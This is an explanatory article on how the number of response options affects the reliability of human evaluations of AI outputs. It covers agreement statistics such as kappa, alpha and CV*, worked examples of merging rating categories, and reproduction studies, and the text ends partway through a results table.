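# How the number of response options affects the reliability of human judgements of AI outputs

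## What does it mean for human judgements of AI outputs to be reliable?

In human evaluation, people judge what an AI system produces, such as a chatbot's reply, a summary or an image caption. Developers use the judgements to compare systems, build benchmarks and check whether automatic metrics are trustworthy. The raters may be researchers, domain experts or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. The evaluation's designer decides how many response options each question offers. A common view is that fewer options are better. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists rating scales among five main design flaws behind inconsistent evaluations, and notes that some studies found two-way preferences more consistent than ratings. Whether the common view is right depends partly on what "consistent" or "reliable" means, and researchers use these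 words for several different things.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the sky is blue. The chatbot correctly answers that air scatters blue light more than red, but wrongly adds that some of the colour is light reflected off the oceans. An evaluator could ask raters a binary question, such as "Is this answer correct?", and accept only yes or no. She could ask a graded question, which uses a slider or an ordered scale of three or more points, such as a quality rating from 1 to 5. Or she could ask for a pairwise comparison, in which raters see the answer next to another chatbot's and choose the better one. Any of these formats can include an escape option, such as "unsure" or "tie", that lets the rater avoid a substantive choice.

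The response format affects how much disagreement is visible. When judging the same AI answer, a lenient rater and a strict one may answer yes and no to a binary question, which looks like total disagreement. On a five-point scale, they might give it a 4 and a 3. If they are asked to choose between that answer and a plainly worse one, both will pick the better answer and so agree completely.

### Four things "reliable" can mean

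Human judgements of AI outputs can be reliable in several senses. Two raters may give the same answer, or one rater may give the same answer a month later. New raters may reproduce the original scores, or may only rank the competing chatbots in the same order. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) sets out older terms from Klaus Krippendorff, a theorist of content analysis. "Stability" is a rater's consistency with herself over time, "reproducibility" is agreement between raters, and "accuracy" is closeness to a given standard. A benchmark needs more than agreement between raters in one study. Replication is a harder test, which means repeating the evaluation of the same outputs with new raters and comparing the results.

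Judgements can easily have one of these properties without the others. Say Ana treats any factual error as disqualifying and Ben does not. Asked about the sky answer today and again in a month, Ana says no both times and Ben says yes both times. Each is self-consistent, but they disagree with each other both times. Now suppose that 60% of all potential raters think like Ben and the rest think like Ana. Two raters picked at random will match only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Yet the share of yes answers from a panel of 100 randomly chosen raters will be within ten points of 60% about 95% of the time, so the panel's score is replicable even though its members often disagree.

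Rankings can also be reliable when scores are not, and vice versa. If one panel gives three chatbots mean ratings of 4.2, 3.6 and 3.1, and a stricter panel later gives the same outputs 3.4, 2.8 and 2.3, every score has dropped by 0.8 but the order is the same. If the first panel's means are 3.52, 3.50 and 3.48 and the second panel's are 3.49, 3.51 and 3.50, no score has moved by more than 0.03, but the leader is now last. Researchers therefore measure the two separately, using statistics such as CV* (a coefficient of variation corrected for small samples) for scores and the share of rankings preserved for order. When an evaluation is meant to rank systems, order arguably matters most. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) treats the tendency to produce the same rankings on repetition as critical, because otherwise it is hard to attribute a changed ranking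 to a real change in quality.

Real raters behave much like Ana and Ben. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated, on a five-point scale, how similar two chatbot answers to the same prompt were. Each rater saw three of the pairs a second time, with the two answers swapped and at least a dozen other items in between. In 16 of the 24 repeats the rater gave the same overall rating, and in the other eight the rating changed by one point. Different raters agreed less closely. Only 78.1% of comparisons between them fell within one point, and Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.373. When they rated only similarity of meaning, raters repeated their own ratings more often (19 of 24) but agreed with each other slightly less (alpha 0.329). However, 24 repeats is a small sample,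 and raters may have remembered their earlier ratings despite the items in between.

People appear less consistent when more time passes between ratings. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowd workers label the same texts twice, two weeks apart, in four tasks with two or three response options each. The workers matched their own earlier answers 74.2% of the time and one another's 66.7% of the time. Agreement was probably lower than average because the researchers picked texts that earlier raters had disagreed about. Still, having few options did not prevent workers from changing their answers, and self-agreement was 74.4% even on the binary question of whether a text was offensive. Answers to graded questions also change. Elangovan and colleagues cite work on recommender systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval,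 and other work that found the least consistency in the middle of the scale.

Averaging over many outputs hides much of the change in individual scores. *Quality Estimation for Image Captions Based on Large-scale Human Evaluations* (2019) describes 509 image captions that two different sets of ten raters judged four weeks apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between a caption's two scores averaged 0.015, so the overall level replicated almost exactly. But the differences had a standard deviation of 0.212, and 15% of captions shifted by more than 0.25. Such judgements may be reliable enough to estimate a captioning system's average quality, but they are less reliable for identifying which captions are bad.

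### The agreement coefficients

Most published evaluations report only agreement between raters, and they use several incompatible measures of it. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Some of that agreement is due to chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both choose "statement" for 20 utterances and both choose "request" for 50, so raw agreement is 0.70. One rater labels 30% of the utterances as statements and the other labels 40%. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the items on average.

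Cohen's kappa is the agreement raters achieved beyond chance, as a fraction of the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Here that is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which is modest despite the 70% raw agreement. The size of the correction depends on how many options there are and how evenly raters use them, so one response format can have higher raw agreement than another but lower kappa.

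In the table, Aₒ is observed agreement, Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance, Dₒ is observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance.

| Measure | Formula | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | matching items ÷ all items | Unordered categories, including yes/no; two raters |
| Cohen's kappa | (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ) | Unordered categories, including yes/no; two raters |
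| Weighted kappa | 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ, with larger gaps counting for more | Ordered scales; two raters |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ, with a distance chosen to fit the data | Categories, ordered scales or numbers; two or more raters; missing answers allowed |
| Intraclass correlation | variance between items ÷ total variance | Numerical ratings and sliders; two or more raters |

Plain kappa is a poor fit for graded questions because it treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. On a five-point scale, a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts a quarter as much as one between 1 and 5 with linear weights, and a sixteenth as much with quadratic weights. The choice of weights changes the result, so a weighted kappa means little unless the researcher says which weights she used.

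Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea of distance and can handle many raters who have each seen only some of the items, as is usual in crowdsourcing. When two raters sort everything into unordered categories, alpha bases expected disagreement on both raters' pooled answers, while Cohen's kappa bases it on each rater's answers separately, as Artstein and Poesio's derivation shows. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, is therefore not quite right to describe the two as mathematically equivalent in this case. For the 100 utterances the difference between the two coefficients is trivial (0.344 against 0.348), but it grows as the raters differ more in how often they use each category.

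The intraclass correlation is the proportion of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the items, rather than differences between raters or random error. It can be calculated for a single rating or for the average of several, and confusing the two can mislead badly. If a single rating has an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the mean of ten raters has one of about 0.81, because averaging divides the rater and error variance by ten. A panel's average scores can therefore be reliable even when its members disagree.

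None of these measures has an agreed threshold for acceptable reliability. Many researchers in language technology accept a kappa of 0.6 to 0.8 as sufficient, but James reports that these thresholds are not universally accepted and that some critics would replace them with benchmarks based on replication.

### Agreement within a group, divergence between groups

In *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023), six pairs of researchers acted as separate laboratories and aimed for a pass mark, an average kappa of 0.7. All of them judged replies from the same pool, which included human replies and replies from conversational systems such as GPT-3 and BlenderBot. Each pair rated appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness on a five-point scale. The pairs started from one-line definitions and had to work out the rest themselves. They rated 50 replies independently, met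 for half an hour to discuss their differences, and rated again.

Groups 1 and 2 re-rated the same 50 replies, reshuffled, until they reached the target, and then moved to new ones. Groups 3 to 6 rated a new batch every round, and none of them reached the target. This difference is a reason to be cautious about a high kappa in a paper, since some of the success must have come from people re-rating items they had just discussed. Agreement in Groups 1 and 2 fell when they first rated new replies, though they recovered faster the second time.

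Each pair then rated 400 further replies and wrote up its guidelines for crowd workers. The study admitted only workers whose ratings had matched the researchers' at a kappa above 0.7 in a trial batch. These are the kappas between crowd workers, first for people using the same guidelines and then for people using different groups' guidelines:

| Crowd workers compared | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
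|---|---|---|---|
| Within Group 1 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Within Group 2 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Between Groups 1 and 2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Within Groups 3–6 (average) | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Between Groups 3–6 (average) | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Agreement was mostly higher within a set of guidelines than across sets, most clearly for humanlikeness. But although the two researchers in Group 1 had reached their target, screened workers using their written guidelines agreed about information content at a level hardly above chance (top row). Much of the understanding the two researchers had come to share was therefore lost when they wrote the guidelines.

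Differences in the groups' guidelines explain much of the divergence. Group 1 took information content to mean how specific a reply was. Group 2 counted sentences and asked whether the information was valid. Groups 3 and 6 scored how much new information the reply contained on its own, while Groups 4 and 5 judged it in the context of the conversation, so a short generic reply could still score well. On information content, one researcher in Group 5 had kappas between 0.01 and 0.09 with the four members of Groups 3 and 6, but 0.39 with a member of Group 4 she had never compared notes with.

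The rankings of systems also differed between groups. GPT-3 tied for the lowest mean on information content in Group 3's ratings (2.77) and had the highest in Group 4's (4.31). Lee and colleagues do not state how many replies each mean is based on, so small gaps should be given little weight, but a difference between first and last place is hard to attribute to noise. The ranking was more consistent when the same raters used the same scale to judge appropriateness, which all six groups understood in roughly the same way. GPT-3 came first in five groups and second in the other.

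Lee and colleagues suggest that the push for agreement itself drives groups apart, as each sets its own precedents. Their evidence for this is weaker, because every group tried to converge, which left no comparison group. Among Groups 3 to 6, agreement across groups on the two contested qualities was also low from the first round, when they had few precedents. The vague starting definitions may have caused most of the disagreement. It is safer to conclude that high agreement within one team is weak evidence that another team would get the same result. Since every group used a five-point scale, the study also can't show whether a two-point scale would have helped. Raters could have interpreted "informative" just as differently in a yes/no question.

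Judgements can be replicated and still be wrong, because people can share a mistaken belief. A panel that believes the story about the oceans will agree unanimously that the chatbot's answer is correct, and a second panel with the same belief will replicate the result. Validity is whether a judgement captures what it is supposed to capture, and Artstein and Poesio state that good agreement cannot ensure it. Lee and colleagues cite SummEval, an earlier evaluation of machine-written summaries, in which crowd workers agreed reasonably well among themselves and experts agreed well among themselves, but the two groups' ratings were uncorrelated. At least one group was not measuring what the researchers had in mind, and the researchers could not have told which from the agreement scores.

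Trying too hard to get judges to agree can reduce validity. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recount how a team at UCLA sorted television programmes by type of violence and concentrated on getting its coders to agree. The coders agreed, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll argue that when questions draw on people's own beliefs and experience, some disagreement is information about the population, and guidelines strict enough to remove it change the question.

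## How much of the higher agreement is arithmetic?

Two raters will usually match more often on a yes/no question than on a five-point scale, even if their views of the outputs stay the same. Part of the reason is chance, since two people answering at random would match 20% of the time with five equally likely options and 50% of the time with two. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so if chance were the only reason, binary questions would have no advantage in kappa.

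Scales with fewer options often still show higher agreement after the correction for chance, because they also have fewer cut points. A cut point is the level of perceived quality at which a rater moves from one answer to the next. A five-point scale has four cut points, and a binary question has one. Suppose that two raters each form an impression of every output's quality between 0 and 100, that the outputs are spread evenly over this range, and that the two impressions always differ by 8 points. If both raters have cut points at 20, 40, 60 and 80, a cut point falls between their impressions for about 35% of outputs, and they give different answers. With a single cut point at 50, this happens for about 9%. Raw agreement therefore rises from 65% to 91%, and kappa from 0.56 to 0.83, although the raters' impressions are the same in both cases.

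Arithmetic can also raise agreement when a researcher collects five-point ratings and later merges them into two groups. Ratings that matched before merging still match afterwards, and some that differed may now match too. Because raw agreement cannot fall, a rise is not evidence that binary judgements are more reliable.

### A worked example

Say two raters score 100 chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Each cell below gives the number of answers that received that pair of ratings.

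| Rater A ↓ / Rater B → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| **2** | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **3** | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| **Total** | 15 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 100 |

The raters match on the 50 answers along the diagonal and are never more than one point apart. Given how often they use each rating, they would match on 21 answers by chance, so kappa is (0.50 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or 0.37. A researcher can turn the same ratings into two categories by drawing a dividing line in any of four places:

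| Dividing line | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (five points) | 50% | 21% | 0.37 |
| Between 1 and 2 | 90% | 74.5% | 0.61 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 90% | 54.5% | 0.78 |
| Between 3 and 4 | 80% | 52% | 0.58 |
| Between 4 and 5 | 90% | 74.5% | 0.61 |

Splitting the five-point scale into two categories raises kappa wherever the line is drawn, and the best line raises it from 0.37 to 0.78. Linearly weighted kappa for the original five-point ratings is already 0.65, so about 70% of that rise comes from no longer counting near misses as full disagreements. The rest depends on where the line falls. Raters seldom differ between 2 and 3 but differ more often between 3 and 4, where the binary kappa of 0.58 is below the weighted kappa for the full scale.

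With quadratic weights, which penalise near misses even less, the five-point ratings score 0.85, higher than any of the binary versions. A researcher could use these 100 pairs of ratings to argue either that merging helps or hurts, depending on which coefficient she reports.

The linearly weighted kappa is an average of the four binary kappas, each weighted by the disagreement expected by chance at its dividing line (25.5%, 45.5%, 48% and 25.5%). Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, uses a result by Vanbelle and Albert to show that this is true of any ordered scale. This holds because two ratings that are three points apart, for example, fall on opposite sides of exactly three dividing lines, so adding up the mismatches at all the lines gives the total distance between the raters. The same sum works for the observed disagreement and for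 the disagreement expected by chance, and linearly weighted kappa depends only on the ratio of the two.

So if merging the options into two groups at one dividing line gives a higher kappa than the full scale's linearly weighted kappa, merging them at another must give a lower one.

Warrens illustrates the theorem with two pathologists who sorted 118 slides of cervical tissue into five levels, from negative to invasive cancer. They chose the same level for 63% of the slides, which gives a plain kappa of about 0.50 and a linearly weighted kappa of 0.65. Splitting the scale in two after the first, second, third or fourth level gives binary kappas of 0.78, 0.66, 0.46 and 0.66 respectively. The third split raises raw agreement from 63% to 85% but lowers plain kappa from about 0.50 to 0.46. One pathologist put 24% of the slides above that split and the other put only 8.5% there. Whenever they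 disagreed about which side a slide belonged on, the first pathologist had placed it higher, so the disagreement left after merging was entirely a difference in strictness.

### Merging can also lower kappa

An earlier paper, *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* (Warrens, 2010), proves more generally that almost any table with three or more categories has one pair whose merger would raise plain kappa and another whose merger would lower it. Merging two categories raises kappa when the ratio of observed disagreements to those expected by chance is higher for that pair than for the whole table. In the worked example, the raters disagreed on 50 answers, against 79 expected by chance, a ratio of 0.63. Of these, 20 were disagreements between a 3 and a 4, against 12.5 expected by chance, a ratio of 1.6, so merging 3 with 4 raises kappa. The raters never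 confused a 1 with a 5, so merging those two would lower it.

This matters less for graded questions than for unordered labels, because nobody would merge the two ends of a quality scale. In one of the paper's examples, taken from Jacob Cohen's original article on kappa, 200 pairs of parents choose which of three personality descriptions best fits their oldest child. Raw agreement is 70% and kappa is 0.49. Merging the first two descriptions raises raw agreement the most, to 82%, but lowers kappa to 0.31. Merging the last two raises raw agreement to only 78%, but raises kappa to 0.56.

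Merging categories can change kappa a great deal. A five-category table of the occupational status of 3,500 British fathers and sons has a kappa of 0.18, and successive mergers can raise it to 0.41 or lower it to −0.28. Warrens warns against choosing mergers on statistical grounds alone, since the new categories may be more reliable but no longer make sense as a measure of what the researcher cares about.

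### A model in which binary answers do worse

In the worked example, the raters' ratings were close together and the best dividing line fell in a convenient place. A standard statistical model is less kind to binary questions. Suppose that each rater's impressions of quality form a bell curve, and that the two raters' impressions are jointly normal with correlation r. Each rater says yes to the half of the outputs she likes best. Then:

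- raw agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π
- kappa = (2 / π) × arcsin(r)

The formulas can be derived by treating the outputs as a round cloud of points and each rater's impression of an output as its position along an arrow through the centre of the cloud. The angle between the two raters' arrows is arccos(r), so the arrows point the same way if the impressions are identical and are at right angles if they are unrelated. Each rater separates yes from no with a line through the centre, perpendicular to her arrow. The raters disagree about the points between the two lines, which form two opposite wedges containing a share arccos(r) / π of the cloud. They agree on the remaining share, which is 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π. Chance agreement is 1/2 because each rater says yes half the time, and the formula for kappa follows from these two values.

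If r is 0.7, raw agreement is 75% and kappa is 0.49. For binary answers, kappa is closely tied to the ordinary correlation between the raters (*A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data*, 2024), and the two are equal when both raters say yes equally often. So when the raters' impressions correlate at 0.7, their binary answers correlate at 0.49. Binary answers count as a full disagreement when one rater finds an output barely acceptable and the other finds it barely unacceptable, but as a full agreement when one finds it barely acceptable and the other finds it superb.

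We can compare this with a five-point scale on which the same two raters give each rating to a fifth of the outputs:

| Options | Raw agreement | Plain kappa | Linearly weighted kappa | Quadratically weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 75% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Five | 40% | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

By raw agreement or plain kappa, two options look about twice as good as five. By linearly weighted kappa the two formats are almost equal, and by quadratically weighted kappa five options are clearly better. The raters are identical in both rows. *Test–retest reliability of an infectious disease questionnaire*, which describes a German health survey, uses linear weights because they increase less with the number of categories than quadratic weights do.

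The relevant column depends on how the evaluator will use the answers. If she will act on each answer as a label, near misses across the dividing line are real errors. If she will average the ratings of a panel, quadratically weighted kappa is more relevant, because it can be read as an intraclass correlation. In this model, a panel would need about five raters for its average to reach an intraclass correlation of 0.9 with five options, and nine or ten raters with two options.

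However, the model assumes that both raters put their cut points in the same places. This assumption favours five-point scales, which have more cut points on which raters can differ.

### Strict raters and scale habits

Merging response options removes some differences in how people use a scale but not others. One rater might spread 100 outputs evenly across a scale from 1 to 5, giving each rating to 20 outputs. A second rater ranks the outputs in the same order but dislikes extremes, so she gives the worst 40 a 2, the middle 20 a 3 and the best 40 a 4. They give the same rating to only 60 outputs. If a researcher merges ratings 1 to 3 into one category and 4 and 5 into another, both raters have the same 40 outputs in the higher category and agree on all 100.

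Suppose the second rater is instead lenient and gives every output one point more than the first rater does, up to the maximum of 5. They match on only 20 outputs. Dividing the scale between 3 and 4 raises the matches to 80, but the lenient rater puts 60 outputs above the line and the first rater puts 40. Kappa is then 0.62, even though they never rank two outputs in opposite orders.

That is also the ceiling for any binary question on which two raters' rates of saying yes differ by 20 percentage points. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives the general limit. If the rates differ by d, raw agreement can be at most 1 − d and kappa at most (1 − d)² / (1 + d²). With a gap of 40 points, kappa can't exceed 0.31. A yes/no question therefore doesn't by itself correct for differences between strict and lenient raters, and it may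 make the problem worse if the wording leaves each rater to decide what counts as good enough.

Kappa is an awkward tool for detecting the problem, though. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) shows that, at a given level of raw agreement, raters with similar answer frequencies get a lower kappa than raters with different ones. Suppose two raters agree on 60% of outputs. If both say yes to 70% of them, kappa is 0.05. If one says yes to 70% and the other to 30%, they would match less often by chance, so kappa is 0.31 even though one rater is clearly stricter.

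### When almost every answer is the same

Many questions about AI outputs have lopsided answers. Most replies from a good chatbot are harmless, and most of its summaries contain no invented facts. Suppose two raters each reject five outputs out of 100. If they reject the same five, kappa is 1. If they share only four rejections, it is 0.79, and if they share two, it is 0.37. If they share none, kappa is −0.05, although the raters still agree on 90% of the outputs. Each additional shared rejection raises raw agreement by two percentage points and kappa by 0.21.

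The normal model gives the same warning. Keep the correlation between the raters' impressions at 0.7, but make the question stricter, so that each rater says yes to fewer outputs:

| Share of yes answers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 0.49 |
| 10% | 89% | 0.41 |
| 5% | 94% | 0.36 |

As a fault becomes rarer, raw agreement rises and kappa falls, even if the raters are just as good at spotting it. This makes comparisons between formats hard to interpret. A binary question about a rare fault can have a lower kappa than a graded question about overall quality just because the fault is rare.

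*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) points out that kappa is unstable when observed agreement and chance agreement are both very close to 1. It can still take any value from −1 to 1, so tiny changes in the data can change it a lot. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), language models acting as raters agreed on a high percentage of cases for one very unbalanced label, but their kappas were low.

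Graded questions can have the same problem, since raters may use only part of the scale. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which concerns the automated extraction of legal issues from court judgments, two annotators rated issues on five-point scales but gave almost every issue a 4 or a 5 on most of the qualities. This made kappa so erratic that it could be negative even when the annotators rarely disagreed. Linearly weighted kappa didn't have this problem on the two qualities where the ratings varied more, and was 0.40 for the generality of the issue and 0.64 for legal language.

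A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often raters gave each answer. If one format has a kappa of 0.4 and another has 0.6, the difference could come from the raters, the number of options, where the cut point falls, or the share of good outputs in the sample.

### What happened when researchers merged real ratings

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, give an unusually complete account of merging response options. They studied 25 cases in which Minerva-7B, an Italian language model, had gone along with a falsehood in the user's question. One question asked for the population of "London, capital of France". They altered the model's internal activity to suppress the falsehood and had it answer again. Two people then labelled each new answer as corrected, partly corrected, unchanged, degraded or already correct, without knowing which intervention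 had produced it.

With all five labels, the two people matched on 17 of the 25 answers (68%) and had a kappa of 0.54. When the researchers merged everything except "corrected" into a single category, they matched on 21 (84%) and kappa rose to 0.68. (One sentence in the paper gives the first kappa as 0.45. But the abstract and appendix both give 0.54, which also fits the raw agreement and the number of times each label occurs.)

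Four of the eight mismatches were about how the model had failed, and merging the failure categories removed them. The other four were about whether the answer was corrected at all. The improvement in kappa is modest for such a small sample. Changing one rating of a single answer would move the binary kappa by about 0.08, and its rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to nearly 1.

In an earlier round, a language model had taken the place of one of the two people:

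| Pair of annotators | Kappa, five labels | Kappa, two categories |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| One person and a language model | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The mixed pair was less consistent than the human pair with five labels and more consistent with two. In 50 judgements, the language model used only three of the five labels and never called an answer degraded, whereas the two people used four and five. Merging the labels removed distinctions that the model hardly ever made, so the score no longer reflected its weakness as an annotator. Davide and Collovà replaced the model anyway. They also used only the binary distinction in their main results, on the grounds that two people following the same rubric could not draw the finer ones reliably. That seems reasonable, since their main question was whether the answers had been corrected. An evaluator who wanted to know how often the intervention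 did harm would still need the "degraded" label.

Merging helped much less in a study of replies to online hate. In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026) gave crowd workers replies that a language model had drafted and experts had edited. The workers rated how well each reply did four things, such as correcting the facts and promoting empathy, using five options from "No attempt made" to "Very Good". On the 50 items that more than one worker rated, kappa was 0.25. Merging the two positive options into one category and the other three into another raised kappa to 0.29 and the rank correlation between raters from 0.38 to 0.42.

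Martone and colleagues take this as confirmation that some of the disagreement came from nuances of the scale. The rise in the correlation is some evidence for this, because merging would have reduced it in the normal model. But a change of 0.04 could be noise in a sample of this size, and even if it is real, most of the disagreement was about whether a reply was good, not how good it was. An earlier part of the same project used only two options from the start. Six volunteers chose the better of two versions of a reply and agreed just 57% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21.

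Using only three options doesn't guarantee high agreement either. For *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), a benchmark of questions about the game Minecraft, three annotators scored 30 chatbot answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Their average kappa was 0.42, even with quadratic weights.

The choice of merger can also change which system seems best. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* compares language models' five-point scores with the consensus of a group of experts, after merging the scores into three categories. The raters here were models, but the arithmetic is the same as for people. These are the linearly weighted kappas for three ways of merging:

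| Categories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 3, 4–5 (main analysis) | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 1–3, 4, 5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Claude has the highest kappa in the main analysis, and Gemini has the highest in the other two. GPT-5.2 has the lowest in all three, though only narrowly in the third. In the main analysis, all three models had raw agreement between 50.6% and 51.8%. The paper sensibly concludes that these kappas do not support ranking the models.

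### Why merging differs from asking a binary question

A researcher who merges ratings into two categories applies the same cutoff to everyone, whereas raters answering a yes/no question each use their own. Ana and Ben, who disagreed about whether the mistake about the oceans disqualified the chatbot's answer, might both give that answer a 3 out of 5, and their merged ratings would then match wherever the researcher put the cutoff. But if she asked them whether the answer is correct, Ana would say no and Ben would say yes.

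Ratings in the middle of the scale are a particular problem because merging moves all the 3s to the same side of the line, so two undecided raters always count as agreeing. If they had faced a binary question, they would have had to pick a side and might have picked different ones. Suppose that in the worked example both raters answer no where they would have given a 1 or 2, answer yes where they would have given a 4 or 5, and toss a coin where they would have given a 3. On 60 of the 100 answers, neither rater would have given a 3, and they agree on all 60. On the other 40 they agree half the time. Raw agreement is then 80% and kappa is about 0.60, compared with 90% and 0.78 for the most favourable merger of the same ratings.

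The researcher can also see the ratings before she decides where to divide them. If she tries all four dividing points and reports the best one, some of the improvement will be luck, so it will tend to shrink with new raters. With a binary question, she has to commit to a wording in advance.

There could also be differences in the other direction. A clear yes/no question may focus raters on a single property, and they may answer it more carefully than they would rate an output on a vague scale. Merged ratings can't show this, because the raters were all using the original scale. Testing it requires an experiment in which raters see different response options for the same outputs, and there even raw agreement can fall with fewer options.

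## Do evaluations with fewer options reproduce better when another laboratory repeats them?

Merged ratings all come from one panel, so they can't show whether a format gives the same results with new raters. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) compile 26 evaluations of language systems that other laboratories have repeated in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*. They found that seven of the eight evaluations with the closest results across laboratories gave raters three or fewer response options.

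The rest of the table weakens the case for short scales. Yes/no questions reproduced no better on average than longer scales, and the number of raters seems to have mattered more than the number of options. CV*, the main statistic for comparing results, also gives some formats better scores for reasons unrelated to how reliably people judge.

### How the laboratories repeated the experiments

Most of the evidence comes from ReproHum, a British-funded project in which partner laboratories in several countries repeat published human evaluations. They report their results through ReproNLP, a yearly shared task in which research teams tackle the same problem and compare results. Belz and colleagues expected the 2025 round to be the last, but the GEM Workshop's call for papers, *The Fifth Generation, Evaluation & Metrics Workshop (GEM)*, lists another for 2026.

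Finding experiments to repeat was hard. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) searched for papers from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned "human evaluation" and "participants", and found 177. They dropped 61, some because they needed specialist raters such as doctors and others because paying the raters would have cost more than about $2,000. They then asked the other 116 papers' authors for details. Only 20 papers' authors could supply enough. The rest often could not because a graduate student had moved on and nobody had kept the files. Those 20 papers contained 28 experiments, of which 20 had complete information.

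The team chose six of these, balancing them by number of raters, difficulty of the judgement, and the raters' training or expertise, but not by number of response options. Five of the six had flaws or errors that made the team doubt they were worth repeating, so it decided to select more studies and to standardise and correct them first. The experiments that remained probably came from better-documented studies than usual.

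In these projects, an "experiment" covers one quality, such as fluency, on one dataset. A partner laboratory receives the original outputs and materials, recruits new raters and pays them by a common formula. It may not contact the original authors or other laboratories repeating the same work. In the 2023 round, the organisers tried to match the originals in every detail. They later abandoned this as infeasible, and laboratories filled in missing details with solutions agreed with the project team.

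### CV* and P

Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, sets out the scoring method. CV* measures how far a system's score moved between studies:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / |m|

Here n is the number of studies, m is the mean of the system's scores, and s* is the standard deviation of those scores, corrected for bias in small samples. With two studies, CV* is almost exactly the difference between the two scores as a percentage of their mean. An experiment's CV* is the average of its systems' CV* values.

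If a scale doesn't start at 0, the evaluator has to shift it so that it does before calculating CV*. In one experiment, raters judged the readability of questions and answers about children's stories on a scale from 1 to 5. One system's mean rating was 4.71 in the original study and 3.85 in the repeat. Subtracting 1 from each gives 3.71 and 2.85, which differ by 0.86 around a mean of 3.28, so CV* is about 26. Belz and colleagues call values up to about 10 good, values from 10 to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor.

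P is the share of pairs of systems that two studies rank the same way, regardless of the size of the scores. Three systems make three pairs, so P can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and a random order would match on all three pairs one time in six. Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, also treat the order of systems as the most important result in many contexts.

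### The 26 experiments

The table lists every experiment from 2023 to 2025, from the lowest CV* to the highest. The last column compares each repeat's ranking with the original's. It is blank for the 2023 experiments, for which the later overviews give only CV*. A question mark means the overview gives no number.

| What raters judged | Response options | Raters (original / repeats) | Studies compared | CV* | Pairs of systems in the same order |
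|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of cross-lingual summaries | Best, worst or neither | 7 / 7 | 2 | 1.1 | 6/6 |
| Non-redundancy | 0, 1, 2 | 3 / 3 / 3 | 3 | 2.8 | |
| Clarity of texts generated from data | 1–7 | 60 / 60 | 2 | 3.4 | 12/15 |
| Meaning kept by paraphrases (2021 paper) | Better of two | ? / 120 / 120 | 3 | 4.1 | 6/6, 6/6 |
| Ease of understanding of medical texts | Rank four | 98 / 40 | 2 | 6.0 | 6/6 |
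| Meaning kept by paraphrases (2022 paper) | Better of two | ? / 180 / 180 | 3 | 6.2 | 6/6, 6/6 |
| Informativeness | 0, 1, 2 | 3 / 3 / 3 | 3 | 7.2 | |
| Fluency | 0, 1, 2 | 3 / 3 / 3 | 3 | 9.9 | |
| Social acceptability of generated statements | Yes/no | ? / 42 | 2 | 10.5 | 2/3 |
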